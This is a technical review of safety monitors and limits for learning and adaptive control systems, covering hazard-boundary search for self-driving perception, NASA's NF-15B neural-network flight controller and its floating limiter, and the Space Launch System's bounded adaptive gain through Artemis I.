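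A second test flooded the car's network with messages, which delayed the distance measurements. The network monitor detected the flood first, and a monitor on the braking controller later detected its effects. Having monitors at several levels therefore gave earlier warning and helped to locate the fault.

Such a monitor detects only the causes that the analysts thought of. A SMOF-style rule on the gap itself would react to any cause, though later. The experiment does not test this weakness, since the injected faults came from the same analysis as the monitors. The experiment also covers only detection, while SMOF also chooses an intervention and checks that it works.

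This difference matters more when the controller learns. The rule about braking status would still apply however the controller came to decide when to brake, whereas a rule that compared its output with a fixed formula would not, because a learning controller is supposed to depart from the formula. Separately, Guiochet finds STPA's representation of people as controllers in a diagram unclear when a person and a robot are physically working together.

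### Searching for a boundary by simulation

The arm hazard depends on two variables, and an engineer can draw its boundary by hand. *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (Sharifi, Shin and colleagues, 2023) covers a case where this is not feasible, a self-driving car that uses a neural network to detect objects. An error by the network is dangerous only in some situations. If it mistakes an animal on the road for a pedestrian, the car stops anyway. The boundary therefore depends on combinations of traffic, weather and sequences of detections. Sharifi and colleagues argue that HAZOP and fault trees, which trace an accident back to combinations of failures, cannot cover all of these situations, because the components interact in complex ways and the network's workings are opaque.

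Their method, MLCSHE, searches for the boundary with two populations of candidates, one of driving scenarios and one of possible outputs from the object detector. The program pairs candidates from each, simulates a drive for each pair, keeps those closest to the boundary, and mixes and alters them to create new candidates. Splitting the problem makes each search smaller, while pairing preserves the combined effect of scenario and detector output.

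The boundary is probabilistic because the simulator moves pedestrians at random, so similar inputs can lead to different outcomes. Sharifi and colleagues call a region unsafe when the share of its cases that violate a safety requirement exceeds a threshold, such as 5 per cent. They estimate that share by sampling cases near each candidate. If 2 of 40 simulated drives end in a violation, the estimate is 5 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval from their formula runs from about 1.4 to 16.5 per cent. Narrowing the interval requires many more simulations, which take a lot of computing time.

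In tests with the driving simulator CARLA and the self-driving software Pylot, MLCSHE found significantly more distinct parts of the boundary, and found them faster, than a standard genetic algorithm or random search. This held for reasonable definitions of "close to the boundary". The full boundary is unknown, so the comparison cannot measure how much of it all three methods missed. For the same kind of problem, NASA's SYSAI tool fits a statistical model to the simulations already run and uses it to choose new ones near the suspected boundary.

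MLCSHE's results can still apply after engineers retrain the detector's network, because the method generates the detector's outputs directly, without running any particular network. Sharifi and colleagues point out that a boundary found for one specific network becomes invalid when that network is retrained. But the simulations do include the rest of the car's software. If the route planner also learned, the same detection error could have a different result, and engineers would need to repeat the search.

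### Whether the rules survive learning

One strong argument for using SMOF with an adaptive controller is that Machin and colleagues assume nothing about the main controller. Their model contains every movement the robot could physically make, so whatever the controller learns, it can only produce movements that the model checker has already examined. Designers therefore do not have to test every possible learning history. Designers can also build limits into the learner itself, as in one approach to jet engine control, but then the guarantee depends on the learner's structure.

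The guarantee depends on the model's numbers describing the robot's physical limits, not how it has usually been driven. Suppose an engineer got the figure of 0.5 m/s² by watching the original controller drive, although the motors can deliver 1.0 m/s². If the controller later learns to accelerate harder, the robot can gain 0.2 m/s before the brakes take hold. The rule's logic is still correct, but its margin is too small, so a monitor that triggers at 0.9 m/s will let the robot reach 1.1 m/s with the arm out.

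Physical limits also change. Machin and colleagues treat interventions as always effective, given assumptions such as a maximum slope and a maximum motor torque. Worn brakes, a heavier load or a wet floor could make those assumptions false even if the controller stays the same. The rules compare speed and arm position with fixed thresholds, without checking whether those thresholds still fit. For more complicated machines, working out whether recovery is still possible takes a separate calculation, which belongs with the design of backup controllers.

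The monitor must also be free of faults and have perfect sensors, which Machin and colleagues leave to redundancy and conventional verification. That is plausible for a wheel-speed sensor and a switch on the arm, but much less so if the monitor relies on a neural network to recognise people. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, regard safety monitors for such networks as essential in uses like self-driving cars and surgical robots, so the network supplying the monitor's input would itself need a monitor.

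The monitor's interventions could also cause the controller to adapt incorrectly. When the monitor brakes, the robot moves more slowly than the controller commanded. If the controller has no information about the braking, it might respond as if the robot were carrying a heavy load and raise its gain. An adaptive flight controller can make a similar error when an actuator reaches its limit. The speed rule would still hold if the margin allowed for full motor power, but the robot might lurch each time the monitor released the brakes.

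Other hazards never reach the model checker because the analysis misses them. Guiochet says that no single technique finds every hazard. HAZOP-UML covers only those linked to the robot's tasks, and its diagrams do not explicitly include surroundings such as poor lighting. The choice of variables can also hide a hazard. If a folded arm held a long part, the part could stick out well beyond the base while the sensor still reported the arm as folded.

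Masson describes a 2016 accident in which a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping centre drove into a toddler. The child had fallen over, and the robot could not detect him on the ground. A rule against hitting people would not have helped, because nothing the robot observed would have triggered it. A monitor can also miss hazards when a robot learns a new way of doing its job, because the analysts applied their guide words only to the tasks in the diagrams. If the robot starts passing parts directly to workers instead of putting them on a shelf, somebody has to add that task to the diagrams and analyse it before relying on the list of invariants again.

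## Command limits on NASA's learning F-15

The factory robot's monitor checks the machine's speed and the position of its arm, and intervenes just before they become dangerous. NASA engineers first tried a similar limit on the motion of a fighter aircraft that learned in flight. In simulation, that limit acted too late to prevent a violent overload, so they put the main limit on the learning system's commands instead.

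NASA flew the NF-15B, a heavily modified F-15, at Edwards, California, in the Intelligent Flight Control System programme. The aim was a controller that would help pilots after damage or a jammed control surface. Like the X-15, the F-15 uses its two horizontal tail surfaces, called stabilators, for both pitch and roll, so a jam in one affects both motions. The NF-15B also had canards, small extra wings ahead of the main ones. It had no mechanical link between the stick and the control surfaces, so all commands went through a flight control system with four redundant channels.

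### How the controller learned

*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes a controller with a fixed part and a learning part. The fixed part turned the pilot's stick movement into a desired response, used a simplified model of the aircraft to calculate the surface movements that would produce it, and corrected the remaining error by ordinary feedback. A jammed stabilator makes the simplified model wrong, so three small neural networks, one each for roll, pitch and yaw, had to compensate by adding corrections to the fixed part's commands.

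Each network was a weighted sum of between six and ten inputs, such as the current error in pitch and the commands in the other two axes. Larson, Burken and colleagues, in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, give the rule that changed the weights in flight:

dW/dt = −G (Z · B + L · |Z| · W)

Here W is the set of weights, B is the set of inputs and G sets the speed of learning. Z is the learning signal, which combines the present error in the aircraft's response, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. The first term changes each weight in proportion to the error and to that weight's input, so the weights with the largest inputs during an error change most. The MIT rule of 1958 has much the same form. The second term pulls every weight back towards zero, more strongly as the weight grows. With a constant error and a constant input, a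 weight stops growing when its size reaches B/L.

The engineers further restrained the learning with dead zones, which switched it off while the error was small so that the networks would not keep adjusting to a healthy aircraft. They set the dead zones at 120 per cent of the errors they observed while flying moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator. They also capped the size of each network weight.

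A stability proof guaranteed that the errors and weights would stay within some finite range, provided the computer carried out the equations correctly. But the networks ran on a single research processor, with no duplicate to check its output. Larson and colleagues say this kept the hardware and software simple but added risk.

### Limits derived from the worst failure

The team was most concerned about a hardover, a sudden and sustained command for a large movement of a control surface. A fault in the research processor could send a hardover directly into the control laws, overloading the structure and subjecting the pilot to large accelerations.

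The pilots set the first limits. If the networks disengaged for any reason, the aircraft's acceleration was to change from its trimmed-flight value by no more than 2 g in the direction of lift and 0.5 g sideways. An aircraft in level flight already experiences 1 g, so it could reach 3 g at most. The engineers also required that no part of the structure carry more than 80 per cent of its design limit load, the highest load expected in service. The remaining 20 per cent allowed for errors in the loads model and uncertainty about the adaptive controller.

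Bomben, Smolka and colleagues report in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that the team had used a stricter figure of 70 per cent when choosing manoeuvres for the 2006 flights. Measured loads mostly stayed below it, with a few peaks of up to 84 per cent on the ailerons. Those peaks were less alarming because an aileron's actuator gives way before the structure breaks, a protection the stabilators don't have.

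A monitor that calculated structural loads in flight would have addressed this hazard most directly. The team tried to install a load model in the flight computer, but the model, which predicted 45 loads at 20 places on the aircraft, needed too much memory. Bomben and colleagues later concluded that it would have made a poor monitor. They had to adjust its limits after comparing predictions with flight measurements, and on board each adjustment would have meant changing and retesting the flight control software. The load limit therefore remained a requirement that engineers checked on the ground and followed on control-room displays, and the onboard monitors had to enforce simpler limits.

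### Why a table of flight limits failed

The first monitor checked the aircraft's state against a table of allowed ranges. The angle of attack, for example, had to be between −4 and 12 degrees and the altitude between 15,000 and 35,000 feet. The table also limited acceleration and rates of rotation. If any value left its range, the monitor disengaged the networks and returned the aircraft to its conventional control laws.

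Larson and colleagues tested this in simulation by inserting a hardover that pitched the nose up. The monitor tripped at 6 g, as designed, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. The pilots wanted a failure in level flight to stay below 3 g, but setting the threshold low enough to achieve this was impractical because the test programme included turns at 4 g.

In roll, the monitor never tripped because the sideways acceleration never reached the limit in the table. The wider of the table's two settings allowed 1 g sideways, twice what the pilots would accept. A hardover could therefore be unacceptable without violating any limit the monitor checked.

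### The floating limiter

The replacement came from work at West Virginia University. In *Addressing Control Research Issues Leading to Piloted Simulations*, Napolitano, Perhinschi and colleagues (2004) began with 36 candidate signals, including the errors in the aircraft's response, the networks' outputs and the sums of their weights. None proved redundant. In one simulated failure the network's output revealed the problem but the sum of the weights did not, and in another the reverse happened. The researchers still cut the list to six signals, the error and the network output in each of the three axes, to make the monitor simpler to validate. In the version for the aircraft, the limiter acts on the networks' commands.

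It puts a window around each command. Inside the window, the command may change as fast as the actuators allow. The window follows the command and tends to centre on it, but it can move only slowly. Napolitano and colleagues write the upper edge at time step n as

upper(n) = min[ s(n) + w, upper(n−1) + R · T ]

where s is the command, w is the distance from the command to the edge, R is the drift rate and T is the time between steps. The lower edge works the same way in the other direction. A command that moves quickly up and down can stay inside. One that keeps going in the same direction catches up with the edge, and from then on the limiter passes on only the value at the edge, which moves at the drift rate.

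When this happens, the limiter also signals the networks to stop learning. Otherwise they could adapt to the error that the clipping causes and increase their commands further. Freezing the weights is cruder than the correction proposed for the X-15, but it needs no model of the limit.

A persistence counter starts at the same moment. If the command moves back inside the window, the counter resets to zero. If the command stays at the edge for 0.1 seconds in pitch, or 0.25 seconds in roll or yaw, the limiter disengages the networks. A fixed outer range covers commands that increase too slowly to touch the moving window. Crossing it disengages the networks immediately.

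The constants that Larson and colleagues list show how much of a hardover the limiter lets through. The networks' pitch commands are angular accelerations. The limiter's window extends 52 degrees per second squared to each side, and once a failure has settled, the window's edge can drift by 90 degrees per second squared each second. If a command near zero suddenly jumps to 250, the limiter passes on 52 at first. It disengages the networks 0.1 seconds later, when the edge has reached 61, so the control laws always receive less than a quarter of the faulty command.

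The drift rate was difficult to choose because the networks need to make only small corrections on a healthy aircraft but large, quick ones after a failure. The team wanted a nearly stationary window before any failure, so they set the pitch drift rate to only 1. They used 50 for the first three seconds after a stabilator jammed at its trim position, and 90 from then on. They tuned drift rates in the simulator, separately for each axis and each type and size of failure, until the acceleration and load limits held.

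The window could widen because the team inserted the failures itself. Unlike the networks, the limiter needed information about what had gone wrong. After real damage, another system would have to detect the damage and judge its type and size before the window could widen.

### Testing the limiter

The floating limiter reduced the peak of the simulated pitch hardover from 10.5 g to about 2.3 g. In another simulation, with the canards malfunctioning, a hardover produced 11 g without the limiter and 2.5 g with it. The predicted load on the forward fuselage fell from over 200 per cent of the design limit to well below 80 per cent.

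A hardover is more dangerous at some moments than at others, for instance when the aircraft is already pulling high g. Larson and colleagues therefore simulated the manoeuvres they planned to fly, including full rolls, 4 g turns and rolling reversals at 3 g, and inserted a hardover at a different moment in each run. They spaced these moments half a second apart, so a 20-second manoeuvre needed 40 runs. If any run exceeded 80 per cent of the design limit load, the team did not fly that test condition unless further analysis attributed the result partly to the simulated stick movements.

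In a few cases the limiter was what the team called "too efficient". It disengaged the networks within a few time steps of being engaged, or in the middle of a manoeuvre, when nothing was wrong with them. This happened with the largest simulated failures, usually because of the pitch limit. The team solved the problem by replacing the scripted stick movements with recordings of a human pilot, who compensated for the aircraft's reduced stability. That is a reasonable way to clear a flight test, but it makes the result depend on pilots flying roughly as the recorded pilot did. The flight results support this. Bomben and colleagues report no needless disengagements with normal flying and a few with aggressive flying. A pilot might well fly aggressively just after losing a control surface.

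In piloted simulator tests without a failure, switching off the networks changed the sideways acceleration by no more than 0.08 g. In flight, the pilots found the transitions benign, but they still flew formation two aircraft widths apart, wider than usual, in case of an unexpected transition.

The fallback also had an advantage that it would lack on a damaged aircraft. Returning to the conventional control laws released the jammed surface, so the pilot got back a healthy F-15. Bomben and colleagues limited the stabilator jam to 4 degrees from trim, partly because a sudden return to the healthy aircraft from a larger jam would have been too rough. With a real jam, the conventional laws would have to fly the aircraft in the same condition the networks were meant to handle. The F-15 tests did not have to address how to choose a backup for such cases, which is a general question in the design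 of switching systems.

### Flights with a destabilised aircraft

The team simulated two kinds of damage. In the first, they made the aircraft less stable in pitch by applying a multiplier to the canards' response to angle of attack. A multiplier of 1 was normal, and negative values reversed the response. The 2006 flights went as far as −0.5, which had a milder effect than the simulation had predicted. The two pilots disagreed about whether the networks helped. One found that the aircraft flew almost as well as it did undamaged, while the other found pitch slightly better and roll worse.

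Adaptation clearly improved stability in later flights, which used larger changes. In *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, Bosworth measured how far the strength of the pitch control loop could fall before the aircraft became unstable. At a multiplier of −1.5, this margin was 1.7 decibels (a drop of about 18 per cent) without adaptation and 5 decibels (about 44 per cent) with it.

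However, the weights kept changing when the pilot repeated a test in which he moved the stick back and forth faster and faster, and one weight reached its cap. The aircraft followed its reference model more closely each time, but the loop gain was still rising, and Bosworth warns that this could eventually excite vibrations in the structure. The learning rule contained no measure of stability margin, so it would react only once oscillations had begun. The floating limiter would not have caught the rise either, since a slowly growing gain need not produce a sudden command. The cap on each weight was the only limit that acted directly on this hazard, which is similar to the one that destroyed the X-15-3.

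### Flights with a jammed stabilator

The second kind of damage was a left stabilator that stayed at its trim position, or 2 or 4 degrees away from it. With the surface jammed, pulling the stick back made the aircraft roll faster than it pitched. Two pilots flew in formation and rated how precisely they could hold position, using the Cooper-Harper scale, on which 1 is best and 10 is worst. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes give these ratings:

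| Jammed position | Pilot | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trim | A | 5, then 3 on a later flight | 3 |
| Trim | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2 degrees from trim | A | 3 | 2 |
| 2 degrees from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4 degrees from trim | A | 3 | 3 |
| 4 degrees from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

The pilots' own adaptation makes these results harder to interpret, as Pilot A's first two ratings show. Between those two flights, he had learned to handle the jam without help from the networks. Both pilots had begun to push the stick diagonally to cancel the unwanted roll, apparently without noticing. That left less for the networks to improve and may also have affected what the networks learned. Bomben and colleagues suggested bringing in guest pilots who had not practised on the smaller failures.

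The two ratings of 7 are more serious. Pilot B had experienced a pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft's motion and keep it rolling back and forth. To find the cause, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes put the weights recorded at the end of each flight task into a computer model of the aircraft. For the jam at 2 degrees, the main cause was a weight in the pitch network that fed roll commands into pitch. This weight was meant to cancel the coupling between the two axes. It reduced the coupling but also distorted the roll response.

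A weight in the roll network could have corrected this. In the model, moving it from −0.15 to its cap of −0.5 restored a normal roll response. In flight the weight hardly changed, because the errors during the oscillation were too small to leave the dead zone, which the team had added to prevent the networks from learning too much. The floating limiter offered no protection because its window was designed to allow fast back-and-forth movements.

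*Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, describes a further fault in the choice of inputs to the networks. One input was the output of the fixed part's feedback, which came from the same error as the learning signal. The two usually had the same sign, so that input's weight tended to grow in one direction only, effectively raising the feedback gain. Signals between the research processor and the flight computer also arrived 50 to 60 milliseconds late. As with the heater, the higher gain and the delay together caused oscillation, which increased the error and made the weight grow even faster.

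In a redesigned version, the team removed that input, used a single dead zone for each axis, slowed the learning during large commands, made the weights decay over time and changed the yaw controller. With the stabilator jammed at trim, the largest error in roll rate during a series of banked turns fell from about 14 degrees per second without adaptation to 7 with the new networks. The average rating for precise formation flying was 4 without adaptation, 5 with the original networks and 3 with the new ones. The improvement is plausible, but there were very few ratings, and because the team made five changes together, the flights can't show which of them mattered.

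A larger problem is that Bomben and colleagues had to tune the original system extensively to make it work across the flight envelope, which they say "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure". The safeguards have the same problem, because the team tuned the dead zones for a healthy aircraft and the limiter for a known list of failures.

### Combining several monitors into one measure of confidence

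Napolitano and colleagues had dealt with too many signals by dropping most of them. In *Information fusion schemes for real time risk assessment in adaptive control systems*, Mladenovski (2004), at the same university, proposed keeping four monitors and combining them into a single measure of how far to trust the network. This work concerned the programme's first-generation network, which corrected estimates of the aircraft's aerodynamic properties instead of adding to the commands. It stores what it has learned as a set of points, called neurons. The monitors measure the distance from each new data point to the nearest neuron, the second nearest, the neighbours of the nearest, and a set of neurons outside that neighbourhood. Large distances mean that the network represents the current data badly.

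Mladenovski first scales each distance to lie between 0 and 1 and treats it as a degree of belief that the network is unreliable. Dempster-Shafer theory, a method for combining evidence from several sources, supplies a way to merge two such beliefs, m₁ and m₂:

m₁₂ = (m₁m₂)ⁿ / [ (m₁m₂)ⁿ + ((1 − m₁)(1 − m₂))ⁿ ]

With n = 1, this is the standard rule, which assumes independent sources. The four monitors are far from independent because they all measure the same network, so Mladenovski uses a variant that Murphy developed for mobile robots, with n = 0.5, which gives less weight to agreement between related sources. If two monitors give distrust values of 0.8 and 0.6, the standard rule gives a combined distrust of 0.86, while the variant gives 0.71.

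With more than two monitors, the variant's result depends on the order in which their beliefs are combined. Mladenovski proves that combining them from smallest to largest gives the highest result and the reverse order gives the lowest. The variant therefore outputs a range of confidence, and a widening range is a warning.

The second method uses fuzzy inference, which replaces sharp thresholds with overlapping categories. Each monitor's reading can be partly "good", "normal" or "bad", and a separate rule assigns a level of confidence to each combination. Three categories and four monitors give 3⁴ = 81 rules. The result is a single number, which a display could show as a traffic light, from green for very high confidence to red for very low.

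Mladenovski tested both methods on nine F-15 simulator data sets, seven with a jammed or partly missing control surface and two without a failure. When the aircraft lost half of its left stabilator, the confidence range dropped below 0.4, and the network's output remained untrustworthy for about three seconds. A right aileron jammed at −3 degrees caused only a brief dip, to between 0.8 and 0.9. With the same aileron jammed at +3 degrees, the first method showed a clear drop, while the fuzzy method showed almost none.

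These tests show that the combined figure responds to a sudden change in the aircraft. They do not establish a threshold for disengagement or a false-alarm rate, because two data sets without failures are far too few. The scaling could also hide problems. It divides each reading by the largest one so far, so a large error early in a flight would make later errors look small.

It is also unclear what a pilot should do with the warning. Confidence falls just after a failure, while the network is still learning the new conditions, and a monitor that disengaged the network then would remove it when the pilot most needed help. *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* addresses part of this problem with a detector that separates passing disturbances from failures by how unusual the data are and for how long. The paper also attaches a "validity index" to each of the network's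 outputs. But a network can represent its data well and still produce a correction that makes the aircraft harder to fly, as the pitch network did for Pilot B. None of Mladenovski's nine data sets tested whether the network's corrections had this effect.

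## The bounded adaptive gain of the Space Launch System

The adaptive augmenting control on NASA's Space Launch System (SLS), the rocket that launches the Artemis missions to the Moon, changes one number for each of the three axes. The limits on that number are the same whatever has gone wrong. This is a much smaller system than the three neural networks on NASA's F-15, which had between 18 and 30 adjustable weights and output limits that engineers tuned for a list of known failures.

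### Hazards from wrong models

A large rocket steers by swivelling its engine nozzles. The air tends to turn it sideways, so it needs constant correction, like a pole balanced on a hand. The rocket topples if the control gain is too low, but if the gain is too high, the engines can excite the rocket's own vibrations. A long rocket bends in flight, and its gyroscopes measure the bending along with the rotation, so the engines respond to both. With too much gain or the wrong timing, that response makes the bending worse. The same feedback can amplify propellant sloshing in the tanks. The safe gain therefore has both a lower and an upper limit, which engineers calculate from models made before the flight.

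*Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues, 2023) lists three rockets lost because such models were wrong. The first Pegasus XL failed in 1994 because a poor aerodynamic model had led to inadequate control. A Conestoga was lost in 1995. Its designers had the wrong frequency for one of its bending modes, and nobody had vibration-tested the complete vehicle. The steering system oscillated until it ran out of hydraulic fluid. In 1998 the first Delta III also ran out of hydraulic fluid, after a modelling error produced excessive roll commands.

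VanZwieten and colleagues think an adaptive gain might have saved all three. This judgement, made in hindsight, is most plausible for the Conestoga, where a lower gain would have weakened the oscillation and used less fluid.

The SLS already had a conventional controller with scheduled gains, which could handle every variation its designers expected. Adaptation would therefore help only in unexpected conditions, and the rest of the time it would be one more thing that could fail. The engineers' first rule, "do no harm", was that the adaptive part should do almost nothing inside the design envelope, the range of conditions for which they had designed the fixed controller.

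### One number and three terms

The adaptive part multiplies the fixed controller's command by a gain, k. When k is 1, the rocket flies on its fixed controller alone. Leaving out the limits and simplifying one filter, VanZwieten and colleagues write the rule for changing k as

(1/c) dk/dt = Ke·ye − Ks·ys − (k − 1)

The constant c sets how fast the gain responds, and Ke and Ks are fixed weights.

The first term raises the gain. The flight computer runs a simple model of how the rocket should respond to its commands, and ye measures how far the real motion departs from the model's prediction. A large error suggests that the rocket is responding too sluggishly.

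The second term lowers the gain. A filter picks out rapid oscillation in the steering command, and ys measures its power. The idea came from the MH-96 on the X-15, though that controller deliberately kept its gain at the edge of oscillation.

The third term pulls k back towards 1. When there is no error or oscillation, only this term remains, and the rocket returns to its fixed controller.

Suppose the tracking error makes Ke·ye equal to 0.6 and a slight oscillation makes Ks·ys equal to 0.1. The gain stops changing when the right-hand side is zero, so

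k = 1 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.5

and the steering commands become half as strong again. Pei and Rothhaar, in *Demonstration of the Space Launch System Augmenting Adaptive Control Algorithm*, give the filter's cut-off frequency as 0.15 hertz, which makes c about 0.94 per second. In the simplified equation, the gain then covers almost two-thirds of the distance to its new value in about a second.

If the error grows until Ke·ye reaches 1.7, the same sum gives 2.6. With an upper limit of 2, the gain stops there and the controller applies less correction than the rule specifies.

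Pei and Rothhaar demonstrated this by balancing a 64-centimetre pole on a motorised cart. They weakened the fixed controller by multiplying its gain by a chosen factor. Without adaptation, the pole began to fall at a factor of 0.52. With adaptation and a factor of 0.4, k rose to about 1.7, and the product of 0.68 was enough to keep the pole up. At a factor of 0.27, k was at its limit of 2 and the product was 0.54, just above the 0.52 at which the pole had begun to fall. The adaptive gain could not have compensated for much further weakening.

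Tests on the cart also revealed a fault that simulations had missed. A slight increase in the fixed gain made k drop sharply, because noise of unknown origin was passing through the oscillation filter. Electrical noise had lowered the X-15's gain in a similar way. Pei and Rothhaar fixed this by raising the frequency at which the rule begins to lower the gain from 2.2 to 6.8 hertz. This was safe because they knew the cart's dangerous oscillation was at 7 hertz. Designers of a new rocket can only predict that frequency, and the adaptive system is there partly to handle errors in the prediction.

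### Limits taken from stability margins

The early designs kept k between 0.5 and 2. These limits come from the gain margin, the factor by which a control loop's gain can change before the loop becomes unstable. Rocket engineers usually require a margin of at least 6 decibels in each direction, so the gain could double or halve. If the adaptive rule went wrong on a healthy rocket and drove k to either limit, it would use up the required margin without exceeding it.

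Orr and VanZwieten, in *Robust, Practical Adaptive Control for Launch Vehicles*, describe this as allocating some of the margin to the adaptive controller. The allocation is large. In their example of a typical rocket 30 seconds after liftoff, the upper margin is 6.0 decibels, so a gain of 2 puts the rocket on the edge of instability. If the controller wrongly raised the gain to that limit, no margin would remain for errors in the model. A tighter limit would be safer for a healthy rocket but would help a failing one less, and Orr and VanZwieten even suggest that designers might set the upper limit slightly above the critical value.

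The X-15 also had a fixed ceiling on its gain, which was far too high in dense air. The SLS limits avoid that problem because k multiplies a scheduled gain that changes during the ascent. A limit of 2 always means twice the gain engineers chose for that moment of the flight.

The 2023 account of the version used on Artemis I describes two adjustable limits, kmin and kmax, but doesn't give their values. Pei and Rothhaar give the SLS limits as 0.5 and 2. Artemis I probably flew with those values, although engineers were updating the rocket's parameters until 2022.

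The flown version applies its limits before the last filter, so the filter smooths a signal already within bounds. With the damping that Pei and Rothhaar list, the filter does not overshoot, so k also stays within the limits. An earlier version also limited how quickly each term could change the gain. In *Space Launch System Implementation of Adaptive Augmenting Control*, Wall, Orr and VanZwieten (2014) explain this as protection against large or spurious inputs.

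The published accounts describe no separate run-time monitor that disengages the adaptive gain if it malfunctions. The error and oscillation signals detect problems with the rocket, so the limits on the gain have to contain any problem with the adaptation. The choice of limits therefore matters more than it did on the F-15, where a limiter could switch the networks off.

### Stability analysis of a nonlinear rule

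Gain margins are defined for linear systems whose properties stay constant. An adaptive gain violates both assumptions because it depends on the square of the oscillation and changes during the flight. A loop can be stable at every fixed gain between 0.5 and 2 and still become unstable if the gain swings between those limits at the wrong moments.

NASA therefore spent two years on a special assessment, summarised in *Evaluating the Stability of NASA's Space Launch System with Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Hannan and Wall, 2017). One analysis used the circle criterion, a stability test for control loops containing a gain that varies in any way between two limits. The test is deliberately pessimistic because it allows for variations that the real rule would never produce. It gave engineers a way to check the limits, which the assessment recommends tightening if a later rocket has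 less margin.

In another analysis, engineers sought a Lyapunov proof, which requires finding an energy-like quantity that can only decrease as the system runs. They found a proof only after changing the rule, for example by driving the adaptation with the same signal that the gain multiplies. The SLS programme adopted the recommended changes. The proof covers the terms that raise the gain and return it to 1, but omits the term that lowers it and the limits on the gain. Engineers analysed the missing term using describing functions, the method that NASA's reviewers had applied to the X-15's oscillation.

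The assessment also measured the benefit of adaptation in a detailed simulation. Engineers changed the fixed gain until the rocket became unstable, first without adaptation and then with it. Adaptation added 5 decibels of gain margin on average, close to the 6 decibels that its limits allow. It reduced phase margin, a measure of how much extra delay the loop can tolerate, by about 5 degrees. The guideline for phase margin is 30 degrees.

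### Monte Carlo runs and stressing cases

In a Monte Carlo simulation, engineers run thousands of virtual launches with randomly varied conditions. A typical SLS set varies about 450 quantities, including winds, thrust and propellant slosh. The adaptive gain hardly affected performance in these runs. It still made little difference when engineers doubled most of the variations, except as the two solid boosters burned out. The boosters can lose thrust at different rates, which turns the rocket sideways, and the adaptive gain helped to control this.

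These results are good evidence that the adaptive controller does no harm. They provide little evidence about whether it can rescue the vehicle, because the fixed controller could cope with nearly everything in the runs. To test rescue, engineers had to write scenarios in which the fixed controller would fail.

Orr and VanZwieten began with ten test cases. In one, they tripled the aerodynamic moment, the turning effect of the air, and added a severe change of wind. The rocket was lost with the fixed controller but survived with adaptation, which raised the gain k towards 1.5. In another, they doubled the first bending mode's effect on the sensors and lowered its frequency by 30 per cent. Frequency errors are usually 5 to 10 per cent, based on test data. The rocket again survived only with adaptation, which this time reduced k almost to 0.5.

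By the time of the special assessment there were 48 such cases. The assessment acknowledges that there may be failure scenarios nobody has identified. Most of the cases also involve the kinds of modelling error that the adaptive rule was meant to correct, so success in them shows that the rule works on those kinds of error.

### Flying an F/A-18 as a rocket

In November and December 2013, NASA tested the SLS software on an F/A-18 fighter. *Launch Vehicle Manual Steering with Adaptive Augmenting Control* (Hanson, Miller and colleagues, 2015) explains how a special controller suppressed the fighter's natural response and made it turn as slowly as the SLS. The pilot started each run with the nose about 35 degrees up, and the SLS software then lowered it at 0.75 degrees per second for about 70 seconds. NASA's counts of these runs vary from 95 to more than 100.

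A simulation aboard the aircraft modelled the rocket's bending, slosh and failures, and recorded a "loss of vehicle" when the simulated loads or bending became too large. The experiment used only the pitch axis. In one scenario, the simulated rocket was more unstable than expected, met a sudden change of wind and had two engine actuators fail. It was lost under the fixed controller but survived with the adaptive gain.

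In a scenario with excessive gain and unstable bending, the adaptive gain restored stability in simulation but only delayed the loss of stability in flight. The ailerons used to reproduce the bending motion were more effective than the engineers had assumed. This modelling error in the experiment made the instability too large for the adaptive gain to correct.

The most direct test used the fighter's own structure. Engineers removed the filters that normally keep its controller from exciting a vibration of the airframe, then adjusted the rocket's software until the software and the airframe formed an unstable loop. The adaptive gain suppressed the vibration. In this test, at least, the oscillation was real, although the engineers had measured its frequency beforehand.

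### When a pilot steers

NASA was also considering letting astronauts steer the SLS by hand. Two test pilots flew 25 of the runs with a prototype of this mode, and Hanson and colleagues found that it conflicted with the adaptive gain.

Quick stick movements passed through the oscillation filter, so the rule lowered the gain, k. The rocket became less responsive and the pilot moved the stick harder, which lowered k again. This happened even with a healthy rocket in normal conditions. In a run with two simulated actuator failures, k swung between 0.5 and 2, and the pilot reported an oscillation that seemed to be growing. The gain stayed within its permitted range, but its changes made the rocket's response unpredictable.

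When the pilot flew the same case again with gentler movements, the swings disappeared. Gentle steering is a weak safeguard because, as Hanson and colleagues point out, astronauts would probably steer by hand only after a failure, when people tend to move the controls more aggressively.

Adaptation helped in some of the piloted runs. One pilot completed the run with adaptation, but without it he set the simulated propellant sloshing so violently that the rocket exceeded its load limit after 48 seconds. The prototype was prone to pilot-induced oscillation with or without adaptation, so the adaptive gain did not cause all the problems. Hanson and colleagues still advised against combining manual control with adaptation without design changes, such as filtering the pilot's commands.

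The rule treats rapid oscillation as a sign that the gain is too high. That was wrong when pilots steered manually, and Hanson and colleagues accept that it might also be wrong for some unmodelled vibration, although nobody has identified one on the SLS. Lowering the gain could fail to stop such a vibration or even strengthen it.

### Artemis I and Artemis II

The SLS first flew on 16 November 2022, without a crew, and the adaptive gain was active until the main engines shut down. According to the 2023 account by VanZwieten and colleagues, k stayed within 10 per cent of 1 for most of the ascent. In yaw, it moved outside that range between 110 and 130 seconds, as the boosters burned out. Engineers had expected a response then, and it stayed well within the range they had seen in simulations.

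The roll gain was more active than predicted after the boosters separated. VanZwieten and colleagues attribute this to friction in the bearings on which the main engines swivel. When they added this friction to their simulations, roll activity increased there too.

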